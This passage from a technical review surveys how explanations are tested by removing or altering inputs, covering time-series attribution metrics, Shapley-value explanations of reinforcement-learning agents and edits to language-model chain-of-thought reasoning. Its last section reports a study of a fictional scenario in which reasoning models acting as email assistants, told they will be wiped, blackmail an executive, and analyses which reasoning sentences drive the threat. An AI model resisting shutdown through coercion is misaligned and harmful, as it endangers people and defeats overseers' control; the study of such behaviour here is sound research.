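Their experiment with integrated gradients shows how much the order of removal affects results. The data come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and the model predicts death in hospital. When they removed the 10% of readings with the largest scores, ignoring sign, 97.4% of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the same scores with signs included, only 85.5% did, a lower and therefore better figure than Extrmask's 93.0%.

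The metric they used to compare TIMING with integrated gradients avoids this, because it adds up the changes as readings are removed one by one. If x_k is the record with the top k readings removed, this cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

CPD = Σ over k from 0 to K − 1 of ‖f(x_k) − f(x_(k+1))‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. With two classes, a change of 0.3 in the risk of death also changes the probability of survival by 0.3, so the sum is 0.6. The two readings above would therefore add up to 1.2 instead of cancelling out.

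The table compares CPD with ordinary comprehensiveness on MIMIC-III. Gradient SHAP is a gradient-based approximation to SHAP. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, top 20% removed (percentage points) | CPD, 50 readings, zeros | CPD, 10% of readings, zeros | CPD, 10% of readings, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.549 | 0.243 |
| TIMING | 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.597 | 0.250 |
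| Gradient SHAP | 0.6 | 0.327 | 0.522 | 0.250 |
| Extrmask | 23.4 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.154 |
| TimeX++ | −0.9 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| ContraLSP | 12.7 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP rank far ahead on comprehensiveness, but plain integrated gradients ranks above both on CPD. This is partly because mask methods are designed to preserve the prediction, so they gain little by keeping readings that count against it, while CPD rewards finding readings that count either for or against it. But Extrmask and ContraLSP also did poorly on a companion metric that removes the lowest-scoring readings first, where predictions should barely change, because they had given low scores to readings that clearly affected the model.

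The replacement rule favours integrated gradients in the main comparison because Jang and colleagues fill the gaps with zeros, and integrated gradients also computes its scores from a baseline of zero. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of match with BERT. The last column shows the results when averages fill the gaps instead. The CPD of integrated gradients falls by more than half and Gradient SHAP slightly overtakes it, but integrated gradients still beats all three mask methods. The match therefore seems to explain only part of its lead over them.

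CPD is also exposed to unrealistic inputs. Zeros and averages both ignore the surrounding readings, and the calculation does not separate a change caused by lost information from one caused by an implausible record. Adding up absolute changes may even make this worse. If a strange gap raises the prediction by 0.2 and the next gap lowers it by 0.2, the changes cancel out in comprehensiveness, but CPD counts both in the explanation's favour. Jang and colleagues warn of a related weakness, in which a method could inflate its CPD by alternating between positive and negative readings.

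### Replacement values that resemble a class

Baer and colleagues tested their suspicion that a replacement value such as zero can suit one class better than another. They used four time-series datasets, two neural networks and five explanation methods, and measured the degradation score, which compares two orders of removal:

DS = average over k of [f(x without the k lowest-scoring readings) − f(x without the k highest-scoring readings)]

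The subtraction removes any effect that the replacement value has regardless of position. To reveal differences between classes, they also subtract a penalty. With two classes, the adjusted score is

DS_c = mean DS − ½·|DS₁ − DS₀|

If both classes have the same number of series, this equals the lower of the two class scores.

On FordA, one combination of network and explanation method had a mean degradation score of 0.205 when removed values were replaced with zeros, but an adjusted score of −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. The test found a clear effect for only one class, although the mean alone suggests that the method works moderately well for both.

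Changing the replacement value can reverse the result of the test. On FordB, the same explanations had an adjusted score of 0.039 when the removed readings were replaced with 0.5, 0.015 with 0, and −0.076 with −1. A negative score means that, for at least one class, removing the supposedly unimportant readings did more damage than removing the supposedly important ones.

Baer and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to biases in the classifiers. The differences could also arise because one class acts as a default. For example, a fault detector may predict "no fault" unless it finds a particular pattern. A normal recording would then have no such pattern to remove, so a score near zero would be reasonable for that class. Either way, averaging over classes hides the differences. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class and testing individual series with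 several replacement rules that push predictions toward different classes.

### A ranking that depends on the rule

The most direct recent evidence about replacement rules comes from *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, October 2026). TempShap gives each reading a Shapley value for its effect on a forecast's squared error, replacing hidden readings with the training average. A positive score means the reading made the forecast more accurate.

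The researchers tested it with a weighted deletion score. Let U_j be the forecasting performance after step j, scaled so that the full input gives 1 and a fully hidden input gives 0. Each step removes another 10% of the readings, and

S = Σ over j of 0.8^(j−1) × (U_(j−1) − U_j)

Early drops in performance therefore count most. S is 1 if all the performance disappears in the first step, and about 0.45 if it declines evenly over ten steps.

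The experiment used 27 training runs, covering three kinds of forecaster, three datasets (weather, electrical-transformer and exchange-rate) and three random seeds. The first test filled the gaps left by deleted readings with averages. The second kept the same rankings and order of deletion but filled the gaps with likely values given the remaining readings, estimated from a Gaussian distribution. PAX-TS, a competing method, scores readings through small local changes.

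| Ranking | Median S, averages | Runs better than PAX-TS | Median S, likely values | Runs better than PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 0.931 | 24 of 27 | 0.097 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, ignoring sign | 0.901 | 16 of 27 | 0.269 | 17 of 27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.892 | 10 of 27 | 0.216 | 11 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | | 0.212 | |

TempShap goes from beating PAX-TS in nearly every run to losing nearly every time. A poor generator does not seem to be the main reason for this reversal. The Gaussian estimates were sometimes worse than simple averages on the transformer data, but when Zhao and colleagues excluded those runs, TempShap still beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

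TempShap probably benefited in the first test from filling gaps with averages, as the test did, although leave-one-out also used averages and benefited much less. The signs of the scores also mattered, because TempShap's ranking first removes the readings that improve the forecast and leaves those that make it worse. With averages in the gaps, this sometimes produced worse forecasts than a fully hidden input did, which pushed S as high as 1.95 for one forecaster. A forecaster that handled missing readings sensibly should not, on average, do worse with some information than with none. So part of TempShap's high score reflects how badly these models handle a mixture of real readings and averages.

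Likely values let the forecaster recover much of what a deleted reading contained. The second test therefore measures information that the remaining readings cannot supply, not which inputs the forecaster uses, so using likely values does not make it the correct test.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Synthetic data seem to avoid the need for removal altogether. Researchers put a pattern at a known position in each series, train a model to recognise it, and check whether the highest scores fall there. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, provides software for this. Each series is the sum of a background, such as random noise, and a pattern that identifies its class:

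x = background + pattern

The software records the pattern's position and offers several ways to compare it with an explanation. One measures the share of the total score that falls inside the marked window. Another, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest score falls inside it. None of these comparisons requires altering the input, so neither unrealistic inputs nor a shared replacement rule can affect them.

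However, the marked window shows what generated the label, not what the model learned. Baer describes the usual assumption that an accurate model probably uses the pattern if the pattern is the only difference between the classes. This assumption fails if the data contain an unintended shortcut.

Rescaling each series to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a common step, can easily create such a shortcut. Suppose the background is noise with a standard deviation of 1. One class has a raised block of height 3 covering 30 of 100 steps, and the other has an oscillation around zero. The block raises the mean of its series by 0.9, so rescaling shifts the other 70 readings down to an average of about −0.5. In the oscillation class, the readings outside the pattern still average about zero. A classifier could therefore separate the classes using only the readings outside the marked window. An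 explanation that highlighted the block would then pass the test despite being wrong about that classifier, while a correct explanation would fail.

Even without a shortcut, a model may need only part of the pattern. If it recognises the block by its first edge, an explanation that highlights only that edge is correct but misses most of the window. Jang and colleagues point out that a model is not guaranteed to focus on the readings that generated the label. In their results on the simulated Switch data, ContraLSP had nearly twice TIMING's recall of the marked readings, but TIMING had the higher CPD, 0.208 against 0.158. ContraLSP may be better at finding what generated the labels, and TIMING at finding what changes the model's predictions, although CPD has its own biases.

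Madsen and colleagues consider putting a known shortcut into real data to be more valid than the other alternatives to ROAR they review, but they note that a model may behave very differently on examples with the shortcut than on those without it. An explanation method that finds the shortcut has passed a useful check, but it may still fail on ordinary text.

The gap between label and model disappears when the model's own formula is known. Zhao and colleagues used this to check TempShap on DLinear, a forecaster whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If hidden readings take their average value, the exact Shapley value of a reading for the forecast is

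weight × (reading − average)

TempShap's estimates matched these values on all three real datasets. This confirms that the software computes what it should, but it cannot show that the average was the right replacement, because the formula for the correct answer already uses that average.

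## Explaining agents: altered observations and reachable states

An agent is a model whose outputs are actions. A game-playing agent, for example, reads the screen, makes a move, and then reads a new screen that depends partly on that move. Hiding part of an agent's observation may therefore change its action, which can change every later observation, whereas hiding a word from a sentence classifier changes only the output probability.

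Most research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects from a given point until the episode ends. An explanation can score part of an observation by its effect on the next action or on the return, and the two scores may disagree.

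### Three interventions in a small grid

Suppose a robot has to get from the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid to the goal in the bottom-right corner. The centre square is a wall, and the square between the start and the goal is a bridge, which is open in half of all episodes. A lamp is green when the bridge is open and red when it is closed. The robot observes its position and the lamp's colour, loses 1 point per move, and gains 10 points for reaching the goal.

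When the lamp is green, the robot crosses the bridge in two moves. When it is red, the robot takes a six-move detour around the other three sides. If the robot is one square into the detour and the lamp is green, it turns back because the bridge is quicker. We assume that when the robot cannot see the lamp, it acts as it does on average in that square. At the start, it goes east toward the bridge or north along the detour with equal probability. One square north, it always continues along the detour, because it normally gets there only when the lamp is red.

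The table covers an episode in which the bridge is open. The lamp's score is the fall in the average return.

| Intervention | What the robot does | Average return | Lamp's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Crosses the bridge | 8 | |
| Hide the lamp at the first step only | Crosses half the time, otherwise goes north, sees green and turns back | 7 | 1 |
| Hide the lamp throughout the episode | Crosses half the time, otherwise completes the detour | 6 | 2 |
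| Close the bridge, which turns the lamp red | Takes the detour | 4 | 4 |

The score of 1 is the number of points the robot loses by missing the lamp once, and the score of 2 is the number it loses by never seeing the lamp. The score of 4 mostly measures the effect of the bridge being open, since even a robot that used the lamp perfectly would lose 4 points if someone closed the bridge. As with replacement rules, the lamp's score means little unless the explanation states which intervention produced it.

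### Blurred screens and missing chess pieces

Greydanus and colleagues (2018) introduced a well-known method for explaining agents that play Atari video games. It blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the agent's output changes, and repeats this across the screen. The result is a saliency map, a picture coloured by importance score. The blurring changes only what the agent sees and leaves the game unchanged.

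Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that such changes are inconsistent with how the game draws its screen, so the network's response may not be well defined. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Blurring the ball turns it into a smudge that no sequence of moves could produce. Covering the ball with the background colour avoids the smudge, but the screen may then look like the pause before a new ball appears, and the agent may respond as it would to that pause.

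SARFA (Puri et al., 2020) explains chess moves by removing pieces from the board. The altered position is often legal, since the opponent could have captured the missing piece earlier. But suppose it is White's turn and a black knight stands between White's rook and the black king. Removing the knight leaves Black in check on White's turn. Black may not end a move in check, so no legal game can reach this position.

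A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed actions leads to it. Many reachable states are unfamiliar to an agent because its policy never leads to them. For example, a strong chess program may never have encountered a position in which it has given away its queen for nothing.

Label-flipping counterfactuals for agents also have to account for which states the agent can reach. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the definition used for classifiers does not apply directly to agents, because an agent's decisions form a sequence and depend on its goals and plans. Closeness is also harder to define. When the bridge is closed, the robot's start and goal are two squares apart on the map but six moves apart.

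Another difficulty is that one output can combine how good the agent's situation is with how much better one action is than another. Many Atari agents estimate the return that would follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man estimates 50 for going left and 48 for going right, and blurring a nearby ghost raises these to 70 and 68. The ghost gets a high score because the estimate for going left rose by 20, but the agent's preference for left over right has not changed.

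Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, measured the two effects separately for five explanation methods on four games and found considerable differences in the methods' performance. They also randomized the weights of the network's output layer, which converts detected features into estimates for each action. Maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method depended less on that layer than maps from a similar method that covers patches of the input. This suggests that their maps are less suited to explaining why the agent chose one action over another.

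Huber and colleagues' main test, an insertion test, starts from a screen of black or random pixels, so it also depends on screens that no game produces.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. Every claim assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions of the map, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. One paper, for example, claimed that a racing agent had recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race. Only three of the claims had any further experiment to support them.

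Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own rather than those 46 claims. They formed the hypotheses by watching saliency maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a maze game, then tested them with ToyBox, software that lets researchers change a game's state and redraws the screen to match.

A tunnel through the bricks was bright on the map, so the first hypothesis was that the Breakout agent had learned to aim the ball at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the bricks move sideways. It became brighter when they moved right and dimmer when they moved left, so its brightness depended heavily on location.

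The second claim was that the Amidar agent used the displayed score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score in the saliency map hardly changed. The correlation between the two changes was between 0.04 and 0.27.

The third was that enemies in Amidar become brighter as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a modest negative correlation between distance and brightness (−0.275). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.028).

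The tests supported none of the three hypotheses. This shows that a convincing interpretation of a saliency map can fail a direct test, which supports the conclusion that such maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The results don't show how many of the 46 published claims are false, because Atrey and colleagues used one type of agent and chose the hypotheses themselves. The Breakout test is also open to challenge, because an agent could aim at tunnels in some places and not others.

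Changing the game's state does not guarantee a reachable state either. One Amidar test started the score at 3,000 and reduced it at every step. The software could draw each of those screens, but players do not begin with 3,000 points and lose them by playing.

### Filling in features from the agent's own experience

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), avoid unreachable states by replacing hidden features only with values from states that the agent visits. This is conditional replacement, using the data distribution produced by the agent's behaviour. They extended the approach in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025).

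To explain an action a in state s, let u(S) be the probability of that action when the agent knows only the features in the set S:

u(S) = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | features in S) × π(a | s′)

Here π(a | s′) is the policy's probability of choosing a in state s′. The weight p(s′ | features in S) is the share of time the agent spends in s′, among visited states that match s on the features in S. The usual Shapley formula then turns these values into scores.

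In the 2025 paper's example, an agent moves clockwise forever around a two-by-two grid, spending a quarter of its time in each square. Each square has a number and a colour. Square 1 is red, squares 3 and 4 are green, and square 2 is a third colour. The agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4. The table explains the agent's behaviour in square 3.

| What the agent knows | Squares that match | Probability of north | Probability of west |
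|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Number is 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Colour is green | 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values of number and colour | | 0.625 and 0.125 | −0.375 and 0.125 |

The number raises the probability of north by 0.75 if revealed first and by 0.5 if revealed second, which averages to 0.625. The colour raises it by 0.25 if revealed first and adds nothing if revealed second. The colour also has a positive score for west, the wrong action, because green alone could mean square 4.

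Marginal replacement, the alternative in the earlier dispute over Shapley values, would draw the colour independently of the number. Half the draws for square 3 would have a colour other than green, and the policy defines no action for a red square 3. Beechey and colleagues argue that scores based on undefined states cannot be interpreted. They also note that most earlier studies of agents used the SHAP software, which uses marginal replacement.

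These scores cannot be averaged into an overall ranking of features. The number feature's scores for the action north in squares 1 to 4 are −0.125, −0.125, 0.625 and −0.375, which sum to zero. Beechey and colleagues proved that the average is zero for every feature and action when states are weighted by the share of time the agent spends in them, because each score measures a departure from the agent's average behaviour.

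### Explaining returns and predicted returns

For an explanation of performance, u(S) is the return the agent would collect from state s if it observed only the features in S whenever it was in s, and all features in every other state. For an explanation of a prediction, u(S) is the agent's estimate of its return, averaged over visited states that match s on the features in S. In the second calculation, the missing information doesn't affect the agent's actions.

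The 2023 paper shows the difference between scores for prediction and performance with a grid in which the best move is always north. The agent's return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the row above, so a forecast without coordinates is 8.5. When the agent is in the bottom row, adding the vertical coordinate lowers the forecast to 8, so that coordinate scores −0.5 for prediction. It scores zero for performance because the agent goes north whether or not it observes its position.

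The reverse happens in noughts and crosses, where an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its predicted return is zero in every position, so no square gets any credit for the prediction. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent has to see those two marks in order to block, so they get the highest scores for performance.

Hiding features "whenever the agent is in that state" can have a much larger effect than hiding them once. In another of the grids, the agent must go east from one starting square and north from every other square it visits. The returns from that starting square are:

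| What the agent knows there | Return |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 6 |
| Horizontal only | 6 |
| Vertical only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

The Shapley values are 4 for the horizontal coordinate and 2 for the vertical one. Without either coordinate, the agent tries to go north six times out of seven, which wastes a move by leaving it in the same square, still without coordinates. If it got the coordinates back after one step, its average return would be about 5.1 instead of 0. The 2023 paper also has a global version that hides the features in every state.

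Filling in features from visited states does not prevent the calculation from including states the agent never normally reaches. In the robot example, hiding the lamp once can send the robot one square north while the lamp is green, which never happens in ordinary play. The example assumed that the robot would then turn back, but a neural network might do something arbitrary, and the lamp's score would include the consequences.

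Readers can also find reasons for incorrect scores. The 2023 paper reported that a taxi-driving agent depended more on its vertical coordinate than its horizontal one, and offered a plausible reason. According to the 2025 paper, the two values had been accidentally swapped.

### Approximation and its costs

Exact scores require an average over all matching states for every subset of features, and 36 features have about 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids this computation by training two neural networks. The first learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from a state whose hidden features are replaced with an otherwise impossible value. As with word dropout, its best prediction is the average over all matching states, which is u(S). The second network learns to output the Shapley values directly. Explaining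 returns requires another network to estimate the return the agent would get with features hidden.

They tested the method on the code-breaking game Mastermind. On a version with eight features and 53 states, where exact answers were available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Typical errors could still be almost 0.1, which would be large for a score like the 0.125 in the two-by-two grid.

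The largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. The two networks for explaining behaviour needed about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates, roughly the same as with 24 features. Nobody could check the explanation scores against exact answers, and the second network's low training error shows only that it matches the first. In one example, the scores were higher for the guesses that narrowed down the code. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence given the taxi error.

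A variant that needs less computation skips the first network and uses one randomly chosen matching state at each update. On the small game, it halved the training time and was as accurate as training with exact averages. Explaining an agent while it is still learning takes more computation. Errors rose sharply as the agent improved when the explanation networks received only one or two updates per agent update, but stayed fairly low with ten or more.

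All these experiments used ready-made features, which a video game's screen does not provide. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compressed stacks of Atari frames into 16 numbers and computed Shapley values for those numbers. It also ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and trained simple models to copy its actions. The table shows the simple models' returns as a percentage of the original agent's. DQN and PPO are two ways of training an agent, and LunarLander is a landing simulation with eight physical measurements in place of the 16 numbers.

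| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |

Linear regression fails because it treats an action's number as a quantity. An output of 6.76 becomes action 7, although action 7 is not in any sense between actions 6 and 8. The LunarLander results also show that agreement on single actions can be a poor predictor of performance over an episode. The decision tree matched the DQN agent's action in 78% of states and logistic regression did so in 73%, but the tree collected less than a quarter of logistic regression's return.

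The simple models were trained without the Shapley values, so their good returns are not evidence that the scores are accurate. The scores are also hard to use because, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge, the 16 numbers have no evident meaning. Their formula fills in hidden features from visited states, but the published algorithm simply calls SHAP at that step. If it used SHAP's usual random draws, the scores would depend on combinations of numbers that no screen produces.

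Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to predict actions from a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The four questions gave feature values in the thousands, but the thresholds in the paper's worked example for that tree run from 0.81 to 20.08, so it is unclear whether participants used the tree that the paper presents. Either way, the study did not test the Shapley values.

### States the agent never visits

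People often want an explanation because an agent has done something unusual in an unusual state, such as just before a crash. Beechey and colleagues' method has the least data for such states.

Suppose someone sees the robot one square north of the start, with the lamp green, turning back south. The robot never visits this state in ordinary play, but it does visit that square on red and other squares on green. In ordinary play, two of every eight moves are south. Knowing only the position, the robot would never go south from there, and the same is true if it knows only that the lamp is green. With both visible, the policy itself gives south a probability of 1. Each feature therefore scores

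½ × (0 − 0.25) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.375

These scores are reasonable, since the robot needs both facts to decide to turn back. Now suppose the lamp fails and goes dark. No visited state has a dark lamp, so calculating the average for "lamp is dark" means dividing zero by zero. The lamp therefore has no score, although an investigator would probably ask about it first.

The approximation by Beechey and Şimşek would return a number here, because a neural network produces an output for any input. Their proof that the method can recover exact scores covers only states that the agent visits, so the number may be meaningless. Rare but reachable states cause a milder version of the problem. If a fault affects one state in 10,000, a log of 10,000 independently sampled states has a 37% chance of missing it.

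The choice of visited states also affects explanations of ordinary behaviour. In the grid where the agent must go east from one square, the horizontal coordinate identifies that square only because the agent never enters another square in the same column. If the agent sometimes started in another square in that column, the horizontal coordinate would be less informative and its score could change, even though the policy was the same.

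An analyst could add unusual states by using records from early in training, when the agent made more mistakes. Beechey and Şimşek use such records when new data are hard to collect, but they reweight them to resemble data from the current policy, which reduces the influence of abandoned behaviour. Without reweighting, the unusual states would have more influence, but the scores would describe a mixture of states that the current agent does not meet.

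With a simulator, the analyst can instead test the unusual state directly, much as Atrey and colleagues moved objects in Atari games. To explain why the robot turned back, the analyst places it one square north and runs the episode once with the bridge open and once with it closed. The analyst can likewise compare a dark lamp with a green one in the same square. This method needs no distribution over visited states, but the analyst has to choose the alternative, and the answer applies only to that comparison.

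## Explaining generated text: edited and resampled reasoning

The text a language model generates becomes part of its later input, much as an agent's actions affect what the agent observes next. So anyone who changes a word in the prompt must also decide what to do with the text the model wrote in response to the original prompt.

### Three questions about one translation

Nguyen proposes that every explanation of generated text should come with an Attribution Contract. The contract specifies the number to explain (such as a log-probability), what stays fixed, which part of the output to explain, how the model generates text, and which items may receive a score. The earlier translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir" allows at least three contracts.

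| Question | Output to explain | What may receive a score | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helped the model predict the last word? | "noir" | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Nothing |
| Which prompt words led to the last word, given the answer so far? | "noir" | The prompt | "Le chien est" |
| Which prompt words led to the whole answer? | "Le chien est noir" | The prompt | The whole answer |

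Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the first question and to "black" under the second. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading an answer to the first question as an answer to the second. Suppose a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and an explanation gives most of the credit to the preceding words of the summary. An analyst might conclude that the document did not contribute and try to fix how the model generates text, when a misleading passage in the document caused the error.

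These choices also affect how the prompt's tokens are ranked. When Nguyen held the generated text fixed in the experiment on 120 factual questions, the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. Explaining a token's probability instead of its log-probability changed the ranking even more, with a correlation of 0.47. All these figures come from integrated gradients and short answers, so other methods may be more or less sensitive.

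### Keeping the old answer or writing a new one

Suppose an analyst replaces "dog" with "table" to see how much "dog" affected the answer. "The table is black" is an ordinary sentence, so the altered prompt is realistic. The analyst then keeps the old answer and measures the probability of each of its words under the new prompt. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word of the old answer | Probability with "dog" | Probability with "table" | Fall in log-probability |
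|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.89 |
| chien | 0.97 | 0.001 | 6.88 |
| est | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| noir | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

With the new prompt, the model would begin its answer with "Le chien" about once in 50,000 attempts. The last two rows therefore measure how the model continues a translation that has already gone wrong. The prompt and the answer are each ordinary, but the combination is very unlikely, like a normal systolic pressure beside an impossible diastolic one.

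By this measure, "dog" has almost no effect on "noir". But if the model writes a new answer, it will probably produce "La table est noire", ending in "noire" because "table" is feminine in French. Keeping the old answer leaves out any influence that "dog" has on "noir" through the word "chien", which regenerating the answer would include.

Nguyen treats these as separate questions, and both are legitimate. An analyst who wants to know which part of a document supports a particular sentence in a summary needs a score for that sentence as written. Finding out whether the model would have made the same claim without a certain paragraph requires generating new summaries. This takes more work because the model may answer differently even when the prompt hasn't changed, so the analyst has to sample many answers to each prompt and decide which ones mean the same thing.

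### Cutting and corrupting written reasoning

The choice matters more when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. If x is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ over r of p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

A sentence in a model's reasoning can affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning that follows. The reasoning also looks like an explanation of the answer, so researchers have tested whether the answer depends on it.

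Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged only four sentences. In separate tests, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer immediately, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, paraphrased the opening, and replaced all the reasoning with rows of dots.

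In one multiple-choice example, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and then picked 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the numbers written in the reasoning.

The table shows four of the eight tasks. The first two columns of numbers are roughly the average share of answers that changed, over all the points where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

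| Task | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

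Some of the changed answers in the second test may have nothing to do with the mistakes. The model wrote new reasoning from that point on, and a model that gets 43% of algebra questions right will often change its answer when it tries again. Resampling from the same point without a mistake would show how often the answer changes anyway.

The dots test has the problem of unfamiliar replacements. Lanham and colleagues used it to check whether reasoning helps merely by giving the model more tokens to compute with. The dots did not improve accuracy, which the researchers took as evidence against this explanation. But accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, and the researchers suggest that long rows of dots may be outside the training distribution. If so, the dots could have hidden a small benefit from the extra computation.

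### When the answer survives the edit

If inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning changes its answer, this shows that the model used the reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the reasoning or corrected the mistake. Models probably rarely corrected mistakes in the four-sentence reasoning of 2023, but current reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering, do so routinely.

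von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They made seven kinds of edit, including a false mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and a paraphrase of everything so far. They applied each edit 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through and sampled eight continuations. Most models reached the right answer in a majority of continuations for nearly every problem, whatever the edit.

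The models often recovered by questioning the inserted text. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the word "Wait" after an edit also helped. One type of edit inserted the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic 10% of the way through the original reasoning. Adding "Wait" after this edit raised the share of logic problems that models solved in more than half of the continuations by 20.5 percentage points.

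A model can give the same answer after an edit because it redid the work. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened most models' reasoning by more than 50%, and the smallest model's by 665%. A test that compares only final answers would score the deleted or corrupted step zero, even though the model had to replace it. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least four times as much after every kind of edit, even when the edit was a correct step from another model. This suggests that stopping and restarting the model changed its behaviour regardless of the content.

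Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including adding false facts. A different model wrote the paraphrases and removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in about 7% of sentences. The reasoning models then continued in the same confident style, and most wrote much less. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, and concluded that the exact wording carried no hidden information. The newer result can also be explained without hidden information, but it means that a paraphrase with the same content can change how a model reasons.

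### Resampling a sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, replace a sentence with different text that the model itself writes at that point. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text given what came before, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences from another context are usually off-policy. This method resembles filling a gap with a generator's output, except that the model under study is the generator and uses only the text before the gap.

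To score sentence S_i, they keep everything before it and let the model write a new sentence and the rest of the response, 100 times. Each complete continuation is a rollout. They set aside the rollouts whose new sentence means much the same as S_i and compare the outcomes of the others with the outcomes when S_i is present:

importance(S_i) = KL( p(outcome | a different sentence at i) ‖ p(outcome | S_i) )

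Suppose 80% of rollouts end in a threat when the sentence is present, and 50% do when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is then 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

Macar and colleagues' main case is a fictional scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that the company will wipe the assistant at five o'clock and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him. The researchers used four open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, two Qwen models and a Llama model that Nvidia had trained further. For each model, they collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail and resampled every sentence of the reasoning. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

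### When the idea comes back

A model often generates an idea again after an analyst removes it from the reasoning. Suppose the analyst replaces "The plan is to threaten Kyle" with "Let me check the other emails", but the plan reappears eight sentences later. The importance formula counts the plan as removed, although it was back in the context before the model produced its final action.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. After each replacement, they search the new reasoning for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample from there and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives before it stays away. They then use only the rollouts in which it never returns:

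importance++(S_i) = KL( p(outcome | nothing like S_i from i onward) ‖ p(outcome | S_i) )

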